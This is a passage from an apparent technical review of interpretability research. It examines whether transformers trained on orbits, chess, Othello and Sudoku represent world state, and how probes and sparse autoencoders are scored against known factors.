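where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions for our own solar system were poor after training on 1% of the true forces. In a larger experiment, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple learner received the true state instead, the same search recovered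 Newton's law every time.

One could object that the network couldn't have learned the force from the orbits alone. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet and a heavy planet follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a planet's path doesn't reveal its mass. To address this, the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test orbit, which left only the changing distance to account for. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their paths reveal the masses. The best formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

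So the network had learned to continue an orbit without organising its knowledge around the quantities Newton used. Its training did not require them, because an orbit can be continued from its shape alone. The paper contrasts this with 2023 work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

### A chess opponent that looks for mistakes

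A network that used the true board and the true rules would never make an illegal move, however strange the game. Balogh and Jelasity test for this by calling a network sound if its top prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample proves it unsound. They trained 24 chess transformers with 12 layers each, using six sets of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, between 94.65% and 99.98% of the networks' moves were legal.

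Each network then played Black in 1,000 games against a hostile opponent. Each game began with ten moves from the training data. After that, the opponent chose the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The table uses a variant in which the opponent adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. It covers the six networks trained in the usual way, by predicting the next token. The last two columns give the share of games in which the network broke the rules.

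| Training games | Legal moves on test games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 human | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

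None of the 24 networks was sound, and another 24 with a different transformer design had similar results. Ordinary errors accumulating over a long game can't explain the failures. At the test error rate of 0.14% per move, the network trained on ten million random games would make an illegal move in about 10% of games in which it replies 75 times. It made illegal moves in a far larger share of its games against either opponent.

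Some of the failures are weaker evidence than others about whether the networks represent the board. The count includes games in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over, and these made up about half the failures of the ten-million-game network in the main version of the test. Many networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board, which would be the same at any length. But the cause could equally be a fault in how the networks handle unfamiliar positions in the sequence, which would disrupt their predictions whatever they represent.

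The networks trained on human and engine games have low failure rates partly because they play sensible moves, which keep the game close to what they saw in training. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random legal moves, the main hostile opponent's success rate against the network trained on 16 million human games rose from about 39% to 86%.

### Did the chess probes look in the right place?

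Balogh and Jelasity also claim that the board a probe decodes has little to do with the moves the networks predict. They trained a linear probe for the board on each network and built a second opponent that picks the legal move that maximizes the probe's error. If the networks chose their moves from the decoded board, confusing the probe should cause illegal moves. For the three networks trained on random games in the usual way, this opponent was worse at causing illegal moves than one that moved at random. Of the illegal moves it provoked in the ten-million-game network, only 14% would have been legal on the board the probe decoded.

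They next compared the gradients of the board and next-move losses. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that loss fastest. If the board and the next move depended on the same part of the activations, their gradients should be related. They were almost perpendicular in all 24 networks, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034. Half of the networks had learned to output the board as well as the next move. In the largest of these, the board probe was right on almost every square, but the networks were hardly any better at avoiding illegal moves.

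All of these tests used the activations of the last layer. Replacing the board there had no effect in Othello either, probably because no layer is left to work out legal moves from it. Even a network that used the board perfectly would have to finish using it before that point, so its board and move predictions could be independent there, as they were in the experiment.

The extra training on the board has the same problem, because it rewarded the networks for having the board available where no later layer could use it. The probes also labelled pieces as white or black, although earlier work had found player-relative labels easier to read. On the network trained on 16 million human games without extra board training, the probe correctly identified the contents of 97.0% of squares, but only 91.8% of squares where there was a piece or the probe predicted one. Karvonen's player-relative probes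 and edits had both worked well on networks trained on the same collection.

The finding that none of the networks are sound doesn't depend on a probe, so it still holds. The claim that the board has no causal role applies only to the board as the probe reads it at the last layer. Extending that claim would require editing player-relative boards in the middle layers and moving the extra board training there too.

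The kinds of illegal move a network makes hint at what goes wrong. If it tries to move from an empty square, or to move one of its opponent's pieces, it probably represents the board incorrectly. Such errors occurred, but the most common errors always included attempts to move a piece that was blocked or pinned down by a check, and other breaches of the rules such as jumping over a piece. These errors could come from an incorrect representation of the board, or from a correct one if the network has learned the rules poorly.

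### A board assembled from local rules

A network could keep something between a full board and no board. In 2024, researchers who examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT proposed that it works out the board with many heuristics, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* repeats one of their examples, a neuron in an early layer that becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on a certain edge square and the next two squares in a line are filled. The neuron then pushes the network's representation of those two squares, and the one after them, towards "yours".

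This rule doesn't depend on whose discs lie in the line, so it is sometimes wrong, and neurons in later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to that line, whereas a programmer would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it to every line.

Othello-GPT has to work out the board again from the list of moves each time, with many partial calculations running in parallel, because it can't keep updating a finished board as a person following the game would. In a transformer, a board finished in the fifth layer at one move is available only to the sixth and later layers at the next. Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to carry a board forward this way through a game of up to 60 moves.

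Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules in the 2025 paper on rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer. A typical rule tests whether one square is empty, the next holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond it holds the player's own, a pattern that makes a move on the empty square legal.

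They then tested whether the network uses these neurons. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns of discs that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one of them. When that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases. When only the other pattern made it legal, the probability fell that far in 9% of cases. The network therefore relies partly on these neurons to recognise legal moves, but it must also have other ways to do so, because most moves kept a good deal of their probability without them.

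The heuristics account is compatible with an internal board, though it is sometimes presented as an alternative. The early rules write the contents of squares into the activations, and later neurons respond to combinations of those contents. Editing one square changes which later neurons respond, so edits work even though no single procedure computes the board. The account does count against the idea that the network applies the rules of Othello in general form. A network built from many local rules should fail on rare arrangements that none of the rules covers, and a hostile chess opponent looks for such arrangements.

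Cao and colleagues measured how well the local rules work when Othello-GPT plays both sides. They sampled each move from the network's predicted probabilities, and 885 of 1,000 games had no illegal moves. That is roughly one illegal move in 500, although the network's most likely move is almost never illegal.

Their unlabelled detector measures the distance between activations at consecutive moves. It gives a move a high score if, relative to their usual values in a legal game, the distances from that move onwards are shorter than those before it. Its AUROC, the chance that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, was about 0.68, or 0.75 with the best sparse autoencoder. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94.

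The activations therefore contain much more information about legality than the length of a step does. At its best threshold, the unlabelled detector catches 66% of illegal moves but flags 32% of legal ones, so if one move in 500 were illegal, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

### States at several levels of detail

There are more than two answers to whether a network keeps the whole state or only what its outputs need. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) distinguishes three levels of detail, based on reinforcement learning theory. In that theory, an agent in one state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. An abstraction groups states together, and its level depends on what the states in a group must share.

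- At the world level, they must give the same reward for every action and the same chances of moving to each other group. This is enough to simulate what happens next.
- At the value level, they must have the same Q*(s,a) for every action, where Q* is the total future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. This is enough to compare actions, but not to predict the resulting state.
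- At the policy level, they only need to have the same best action.

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task in which these levels differ. A language model reads where some objects are and where they should be, and has to give the steps that rearrange them. In one example, an agent stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and the letter must be moved elsewhere. Other containers hold other objects, including a crown. The policy level includes only that the agent should take the letter from the basket. The value level adds which containers the agent still has to visit and what it is carrying. The crown is already in the right place, so its location matters only at the world level.

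Fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved from 3% to 88% for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and from 2% to 92% for Mistral. In models that could do the task, probes recovered the information needed to reach the goal better than the information needed only to describe the world. These models included Phi-3, which had not been fine-tuned but had more advanced pretraining. Models that performed close to chance kept none of the levels well.

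These probes read only the activations at the latest position, from which the model produces its next word. The prompt gives every object's starting location, so the model can refer back to it later and doesn't need to keep the crown's location in those activations. The result therefore covers only the information present at that position, which may be much less than what the model can still retrieve.

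Li, Cao and Cheung argue that Othello can't show whether a network keeps the whole state or only what its outputs need, because the legal moves reveal most of the board. A network trained to predict legal moves would then have to represent nearly all of it. This seems too strong, at least late in the game. With ten empty squares, there are at most 1,024 possible sets of legal moves, which is too few to determine the colours of the discs on the other 54 squares. Probes can still read those colours from the network, so it must represent more than its next prediction needs.

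Language models may even represent a situation from their prompt without being able to use that representation. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier findings. Park and colleagues found that a longer prompt can suddenly reorganise a model's activations to reflect the structure the prompt describes. Lepori and colleagues later argued that the model may not be able to use these representations in its predictions.

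### What training gives a network reason to keep

If a network has to produce only one answer, it has no later outputs to prepare for. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, trained small transformers on an arithmetic problem of this kind. The input is four numbers a, b, c and d from 0 to 15, and the steps are

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16, z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16, answer = z₃ mod 8,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Adding 8 to z₂ adds 40 to 5z₂, which changes z₃ by 8 and leaves the answer the same. For example, with d = 1, z₂ = 4 gives z₃ = 5 and z₂ = 12 gives z₃ = 13, and the answer is 5 both times. The answer depends on z₂ mod 8, but not on which of the two possible values z₂ has.

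Three transformers learned this task from the final answers alone and got every test problem right. In one of them, Belay trained linear probes at 20 combinations of layer and position. The best probe for distinguishing z₂ from z₂ + 8, which doesn't affect the answer, was right 50.39% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best probe for z₂ mod 8 was right 45.54% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The best probe for the full value of z₂ was right 23.80% of the time, about half as often as the one for z₂ mod 8, as expected if a probe reads z₂ mod 8 and picks at random between the two possible values.

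This fits the idea that training on final answers removes whatever the answer doesn't need, but it is weak evidence. The probes read even the relevant part poorly, although the network always answered correctly. The network may calculate the answer in another way or store the intermediate values in a form that linear probes miss. Linear probes could miss the irrelevant distinction for the same reason.

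A network that predicts every move of a random Othello game benefits from tracking every square, because almost any disc can affect some later move and random play leads to many different boards. A network that predicts moves in games between skilled players benefits less from this. Good players choose only a few of the legal moves, so the network isn't penalised for confusing an illegal move with a bad one.

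*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this difference without probes. Its method builds on a theorem from formal language theory, by which two sequences lead to equivalent states exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. A network that works with states should therefore accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same board. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did this, but the version trained on championship games accepted moves after one opening that it rejected after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of the championship network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

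In chess, too, networks trained on more games of the same kind failed less often against hostile opponents. The championship network trained on far fewer games than the random one, which may partly explain its fragility. But more data isn't always enough. The chess network trained on 16 million human games still failed much more often after random openings, and the orbit network fell short even after training on ten million solar systems.

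The network's design also matters. On the walker, the trained transformer had the lowest R-IB and D-IB of the five designs. The other four keep a running summary, which favours a compact code for the position. A transformer needs such a code less because it can recount the moves.

These conditions imply that if Othello-GPT keeps only what its remaining outputs need, it should stop representing the colours of discs that can no longer affect any legal move. These discs become more common near the end of a game. But the neurons that track their colours earlier in the game may keep doing so. Comparing probe accuracy on discs that can still affect a legal move with accuracy on discs that can't would show which effect is stronger.

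## How well do known factors work as a standard for judging learned features?

Researchers can use the state of the world to judge networks, and also to judge methods that search a network's activations for meaningful features without labels. These methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which features the network really has. When researchers know the state of the world behind each input, they can at least check how well the features a method finds match it.

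### One number for each factor

This standard comes from research on images. In dSprites, a collection from 2017, a program drew 737,280 pictures of a single white object, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 columns and 32 rows. Without receiving these factors, a network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each picture into a few numbers, known as latents, and to redraw the picture from them. Researchers call the latents disentangled if each one tracks a single factor, so that changing one number makes the object larger without moving or turning it.

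Chen and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2018, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it compares the two latents that carry the most information about it:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎;vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎;vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

Here K is the number of factors, vₖ is one of them, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the best and second-best latents for that factor. Dividing by the factor's entropy gives a scale from 0 to 1.

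Suppose there are two independent factors, shape and size, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. If z₁ equals the shape and z₂ equals the size, then for each factor, one latent has 1 bit of information about it and the other has none. Both gaps are 1, so the MIG is 1.

Now let z₁ be shape plus size, and z₂ be shape minus size. In half of the pictures z₁ is 0, which gives no information about the shape. In the other half it is 2 or −2, which determines the shape. So z₁ has 0.5 bits of information about the shape, and by the same reasoning each latent has 0.5 bits about each factor. Both gaps are 0, and so is the MIG. Yet z₁ + z₂ is twice the shape and z₁ − z₂ is twice the size, so a linear probe could read both factors perfectly.

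Eastwood and Williams proposed another score in the same year, usually called DCI for its three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a predictor for each factor on all the latents and record how much it relies on each latent. Disentanglement is high if each latent matters for only one factor. Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one latent. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictors are. The first two parts are calculated as 1 minus an entropy, scaled so that an even spread scores 0.

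| Coding | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ is shape, z₂ is size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ has a different value for each of the four combinations, z₂ is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z₁ is shape plus size, z₂ is shape minus size | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable predictor can recover both factors from any of the three codings, so all three have perfect informativeness. The second row shows a weakness of the MIG, which is at its maximum even when one latent mixes both factors, as long as no other latent carries information about them.

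Requiring one number per factor makes sense if a person will read the latents or adjust them by hand. It is the wrong test of whether a network has the information in a usable form, because the next layer can read a value along any direction, including one that mixes many latents. For example, Othello-GPT's linear probes read each square along a direction that combines many of the network's 512 numbers. A score that checks each number separately could be close to zero even though the probes can read the board almost perfectly.

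Some factors also need more than one number. A single number for an angle has to jump somewhere, such as from 359 degrees to 0, although the two pictures look nearly identical. Sine and cosine avoid the jump, but they share the information about the angle equally, which reduces the gap to zero. The scores depend on which factors the analyst lists. Row and column describe an object's position completely, but so do its distances along the two diagonals. Latents that score 1 under one description score lower under the other, and without further assumptions, it is impossible to tell from unlabelled pictures which description is right.

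### Scoring features against a board

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem with axes, because each feature in the dictionary has its own direction and there can be many more features than dimensions. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) grades them using the chess and Othello networks from earlier studies. It defines a board state property as any yes-or-no question about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. The main list has 768 properties for chess (64 squares × 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello (64 squares × 2 players). A second list for chess covers strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

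They treat each feature as a detector, which is on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its precision P for a property is the share of its activations in which the property holds. Its recall R is the share of cases of the property in which it is on. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and coverage is the average over the list of the best F1 that any single feature achieves:

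coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(feature i, property g),

where G is the list of properties.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the board. On 1,000 games, the researchers label each feature with every property for which its precision is at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever any feature with that label is on, and compare these predictions with the true board.

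Coverage and reconstruction can score the same features differently. Suppose one feature is on when the player to move owns both e5 and e6, and another is on when the player owns e5 but not e6. If the two cases are equally common, each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 for "mine on e5", so its F1 is 0.67. Coverage counts only the best single feature, so it gives this square 0.67. Reconstruction uses both features and is always right.

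Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders per game on activations from the sixth layer. The table shows the best scores for the main list.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
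| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features of the best autoencoders therefore contain information about most of the board, though few squares have their own feature. Dictionaries of 8,192 features also had better coverage and reconstruction than those of 4,096, even though the two sizes did equally well on the standard measures of sparsity and how well the network predicted moves from the autoencoders' output.

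The Othello coverage figures need a correction. According to Cao and colleagues, the evaluation suite divides by 192 properties, but 64 of these concern empty squares and can't add to the score, so the highest possible coverage is 128/192, or 0.67. Cao and colleagues don't correct their own figures, to keep them comparable with earlier ones. If the same ceiling applies to the table, the trained network's 0.52 corresponds to 0.78, and the random network's 0.27 to about 0.4. The probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation, and the autoencoder is closer to the probe than it looks.

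A detector that is always on would match a random network's corrected score of 0.4. On average, about 34 of the 64 squares are filled, so the player to move owns about 17, or 27% of the board. For a typical square, the always-on detector therefore has a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.42.

Shortcuts also raise some of the chess scores. Coverage for "the player to move has a queen" is 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one, because the number of moves played is a good clue. For "the player to move can give check", the figures are 0.54 and 0.52. Karvonen and colleagues removed the largest shortcut by leaving out pieces on their starting squares. Including those pieces raised the reconstruction score of an autoencoder on the first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer holds very little information about the board.

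Comparing with the random network doesn't reveal every shortcut. Autoencoders detect check perfectly on the trained network and score only 0.13 on the random one. But chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so the trained network could have copied this from the text rather than represented the board.

### Nine features out of 180

A 2024 research report that Cao and colleagues cite had found much less. Its linear probes accurately detected 180 of the 192 combinations of square and content in an Othello network. An autoencoder with 1,024 features had accurate detectors for only 9 of them, all for empty squares, which can be identified from the list of moves without tracking flips. Using earlier layers and separate weights for reading and writing the features later raised the count to 33.

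Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily overturn this result, because the two studies differed in several ways. The earlier network had trained on 640,000 games and predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, far more often than the original Othello-GPT. The later dictionaries were also four to eight times as large. The most important difference is that the 9 of 180 figure counts single features that pass a threshold, while reconstruction combines features. An autoencoder could reconstruct the board perfectly from pairs of squares and still fail the earlier test on most squares.

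Such combinations are likely because autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. If two discs often appear together, using one feature for the pair keeps fewer features active than using one for each disc. This happens even if the network stores the two squares separately, so a low count of single-square features may reflect the autoencoder more than the network.

### Matryoshka autoencoders on chess

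Researchers have designed new autoencoders to fix problems of this kind, so these autoencoders are a useful test of the scores. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem called feature absorption. In a small language model, one feature responded to female words in general. In a larger dictionary, the same feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate feature for that name responded instead. Someone looking only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

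A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reproduce the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The early features therefore have to cover general concepts without relying on the more specialized ones. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, nesting reduced the rate of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at 40 active features per token. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%.

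On the chess network, the Matryoshka autoencoders' best scores for coverage and reconstruction were similar to those of four other designs, and they did slightly worse with more than 150 active features. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this decline may be due to the network's small size, since 150 features are a large share of its 512 dimensions, and they put more weight on the results from Gemma.

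The tie may also be due to the list of properties. "White knight on f3" and "black pawn on e5" are equally specific, and the main list has no general property that covers either one, so it can't test whether an autoencoder keeps general features intact. Reconstruction is also insensitive to absorption by design. If a special feature takes over some cases of a general one, the score combines the two features and recovers the missing cases.

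The scores do separate other designs. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 features, of which 184 to 260 were active at a time. Reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Matching the sparsity was important because, at default settings, the number of active features ranged from about 33 to 1,808.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, used the same chess properties to compare networks instead of autoencoders, scoring individual neurons directly. Their network, MoE-X, has eight groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to two of them. It reached a coverage of 0.428 and a reconstruction score of 0.840, compared with 0.356 and 0.608 for an ordinary GPT-2-style network. SoLU, an earlier design meant to make neurons easier to interpret, scored 0.306 and 0.343.

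Yang and colleagues matched MoE-X and the ordinary network on the number of parameters used per token, but not on the number of neurons that could be picked as detectors. With 2,048 neurons per expert, MoE-X has 16,384 candidates, while the ordinary network has 4,096. Coverage uses the best candidate for each property, so a larger pool tends to score higher even if its neurons are no more meaningful. Scoring both designs with random weights would show how much of the difference comes from the size of the pool.

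### Benchmarks in which every feature is known

An analyst can list plausible features of a board, but the network may use others. Artificial activations remove this doubt because they are built from known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates vectors of 768 numbers, each the sum of about 34 feature directions from a dictionary of 16,384. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

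The recommended test uses autoencoders with 4,096 features. One score is the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, after each learned direction is matched with a different true one to make the total similarity as high as possible. Another is the F1 score for whether a learned feature is active when its closest true feature is. The Matryoshka design did best on both scores, although its reconstructions were poor. This supports the explanation that the chess list was too flat to show the design's advantage, since 10,880 of the true features in this test belong to hierarchies.

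The similarity score averages over 4,096 pairs, so an autoencoder could score 1 while missing the other 12,288 true features. Coverage instead averages over the known properties, so it drops when one is missing but is unaffected by any number of meaningless extra features.

These benchmarks also show why reconstructing the activations well is a poor substitute for matching known features. *Matching pursuit*, a method that picks features one at a time, reconstructed Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's activations well by exploiting the overlap between true directions, without learning those directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, three common types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings tested.

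The choice of score matters even when every feature is known. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the number of active features that gives the most accurate directions differs from the number that gives the most accurate activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains autoencoders on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations and tests whether common scores that can be computed without the true features rise and fall with the autoencoders' true quality.

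All of this evidence comes from data built so that features are directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound. An autoencoder that fails under these favourable conditions is very unlikely to work on a real language model, though one that succeeds may still fail there.

### What an incomplete list can show

The main objection to grading features against the state of the board is that a feature gets no credit if the network uses it but the analyst didn't list it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own knowledge of the game and may leave out important concepts. One of their features seems to detect an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank on the e-file, which is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is. They collected activations only before White's moves, where the feature looks like an ordinary detector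 for a black knight on e7. If they had used every move and labelled pieces as black or white, it would have seemed to respond to two unrelated squares.

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for a property outside the usual list: whether an Othello disc is stable, meaning it can never flip again. They found features that predicted stability, mostly in the second to fourth layers. These features varied between random seeds, and the researchers note that they may instead detect simpler things, such as discs in corners and on edges.

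Their stability labels are also flawed. The stated rule counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever the colours. But if White holds the corner a1 and Black holds b1, White can flip b1 by playing c1. An analyst who adds a property to the list therefore has to define it correctly, even in a game with exact rules.

Scoring every method against the same incomplete list of features is fair if the missing features are about equally hard for all the methods to find, but not if one method is better at finding them. Suppose a network uses 200 features, and the list includes 100 of them. Method A finds 80 from the list and 20 others, while method B finds 60 from the list and 90 others. A scores higher on the list, although B has found 150 features and A only 100.

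The reply is most convincing when there is independent evidence that the network uses the listed properties, and when the methods have the same number of features and similar sparsity. The editing experiments provide such evidence for many Othello squares, and Cao and colleagues' comparison meets both conditions fairly well. A difference between 0.464 and 0.938 is good evidence that some autoencoders make the board much easier to read than others, but it doesn't show that the low-scoring ones have found less of what the network uses. The reply is weakest when a new method is meant to find a kind of feature that the list leaves out, as with Matryoshka autoencoders on chess.

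Researchers could test how much the ranking of methods depends on the list of known factors by splitting the list, for example into single squares, groups of squares and strategic properties, and ranking the methods separately on each part. To credit features outside the list, they could use output-based relevance, deleting each feature and measuring how much the predicted moves change.

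## Whose description of the world does the target assume?

Splitting a list of known factors shows how much a ranking depends on the list, but someone still has to write it. Likewise, before examining a network, a researcher using any world-state target has to decide which variables make up the world state, how finely to divide them and how to label their values. For Othello, the researcher might include the contents of the squares but not which discs are stable, use single squares instead of whole rows, and label discs black or white instead of mine or yours. The rules of the game don't settle any of these choices, which together form the target's ontology.

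The objection is that the choice of ontology can decide the result. A network that scores badly may lack the information, or may hold it in a form that the ontology doesn't fit. A good score shows that the ontology fits, but another ontology might fit just as well.

The test is empty if the researcher looks at the network first and then picks a description of the world that fits it, as Li and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper on world models. The researcher could choose any function of the activations, such as the value of one neuron rounded to the nearest whole number, and define the state of the world as its output. The network would then represent the state perfectly, but only by definition. Li and colleagues therefore require the researcher to commit in advance to simple functions, both for reading the state from the activations and for deriving it from the world.

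The functions of the activations are usually chosen to be linear. The world often has no mathematical description to start from, so Li and colleagues suggest using "human-interpretable" functions of it, which a person could describe and understand. They admit that this is vague and that, in practice, human labellers' judgements often serve as the function. The restriction that keeps the test from being trivial therefore also makes it depend on human concepts.

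### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, changing the disc labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0% to 99.6%.

Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let r be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = pr in all four cases.

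| Player to move | Owner of the disc | p | r | c = pr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network encodes p along one direction of its activations and r along another. A linear probe for the colour then computes a score of the form

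ap + br + d,

where a, b and d are numbers that training can adjust. To get all four cases right, the score must be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. The scores of the black cases add up to (a + b + d) + (−a − b + d) = 2d, so d would have to be positive. The scores of the white cases add up to (a − b + d) + (−a + b + d) = 2d, so d would also have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore get more than three cases right. The score p + r − 1 gets three, and fails only when White is to move and the disc is the opponent's.

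A trained probe will usually do worse than this limit. If the four cases are equally common, the probe gives each colour a probability of one half every time, like the linear decoder given the records of two flips.

The measured 75.0% is an average over all squares, including the empty ones, which are easy to read, so it cannot be compared directly with the three-out-of-four limit for discs. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73.5%. If it instead got three out of four discs right, it would score about 87%. So the linear probe for black and white did hardly better than guessing the colours, as the calculation predicts.

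Both codings contain the same information once p is known. Anyone who knows p and r can work out c, and anyone who knows p and c can work out r, because r = pc. The pairs (p, r) and (p, c) are two sets of names for the same four cases, so

I(T; p, r) = I(T; p, c).

Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't change under any one-to-one relabelling of the state. But without p, r gives no information about c if both players are equally likely to move next. An Othello network can nearly always get p from the number of moves played.

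Nanda checks this directly in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A linear colour probe trained only on positions with the same player to move was almost perfect, because p is then constant and c equals either r or −r. The probe also worked reasonably well on the other player's positions once Nanda reversed its answers. The three-case limit would disappear if the network computed the product pr and represented it along its own direction, so the ordinary colour probe's failure is also evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't do this.

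Researchers therefore can't avoid choosing a coding by switching to a different measure. Mutual information doesn't depend on the coding, but it also gives a list of moves the same score as the board those moves produce. Linear probes can distinguish the two only because their accuracy depends on the coding.

### Cells, or rows, columns and boxes

The description's level of detail also matters. In Sudoku, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. These rules are about rows, columns and boxes, though it seems natural to describe the grid cell by cell, as researchers describe an Othello board.

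Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell. A training sequence lists the clues first and then the steps of a solving program, including its wrong guesses and backtracking. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes at the marker between the clues and the solution, where the network has read the starting grid but hasn't placed any digits.

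| Question for the probe | Number of probes | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | perfect |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | perfect |

A researcher who asked only the first question, as in the Othello work, would have concluded that the network represents the grid rather poorly.

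A linear function can convert the description by cells into the description by rows, columns and boxes, but not the reverse. The cell description can be written as a value for each cell and digit, which is 1 if the cell holds the digit and 0 if it doesn't. A legal grid has at most one 5 in a row, so the sum of the row's nine values for 5, which is a linear function, is 1 if the row contains a 5 and 0 otherwise. If a network stored the contents of every cell linearly, a linear probe could therefore also read which digits each row, column and box contains.

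The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a grid has two 5s, one in row 1, column 1 and the other in row 2, column 4. Moving them to row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1 leaves a 5 in the same two rows, columns and boxes, so no decoder can tell the two grids apart from that information alone. Kniazev and Fijalkow give the simpler reason that a digit can be present in a cell's row, column and box while the cell itself is empty. By contrast, a probe for whether a digit could still go in an empty cell only has to add three values and check that the sum is zero, which explains why the candidate probes succeed.

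Both descriptions predict the perfect scores for rows, columns and boxes, so those scores don't favour either one. The evidence against the cell description is the failure of the cell probes, which is less clear than it looks. Each cell probe has nine possible outputs, one for each digit, and none for an empty cell, although most cells are still empty at that point. Its 80% score therefore either leaves out the empty cells or partly measures how well the probe predicts the solution. A probe with a tenth output for empty cells would be a fairer test.

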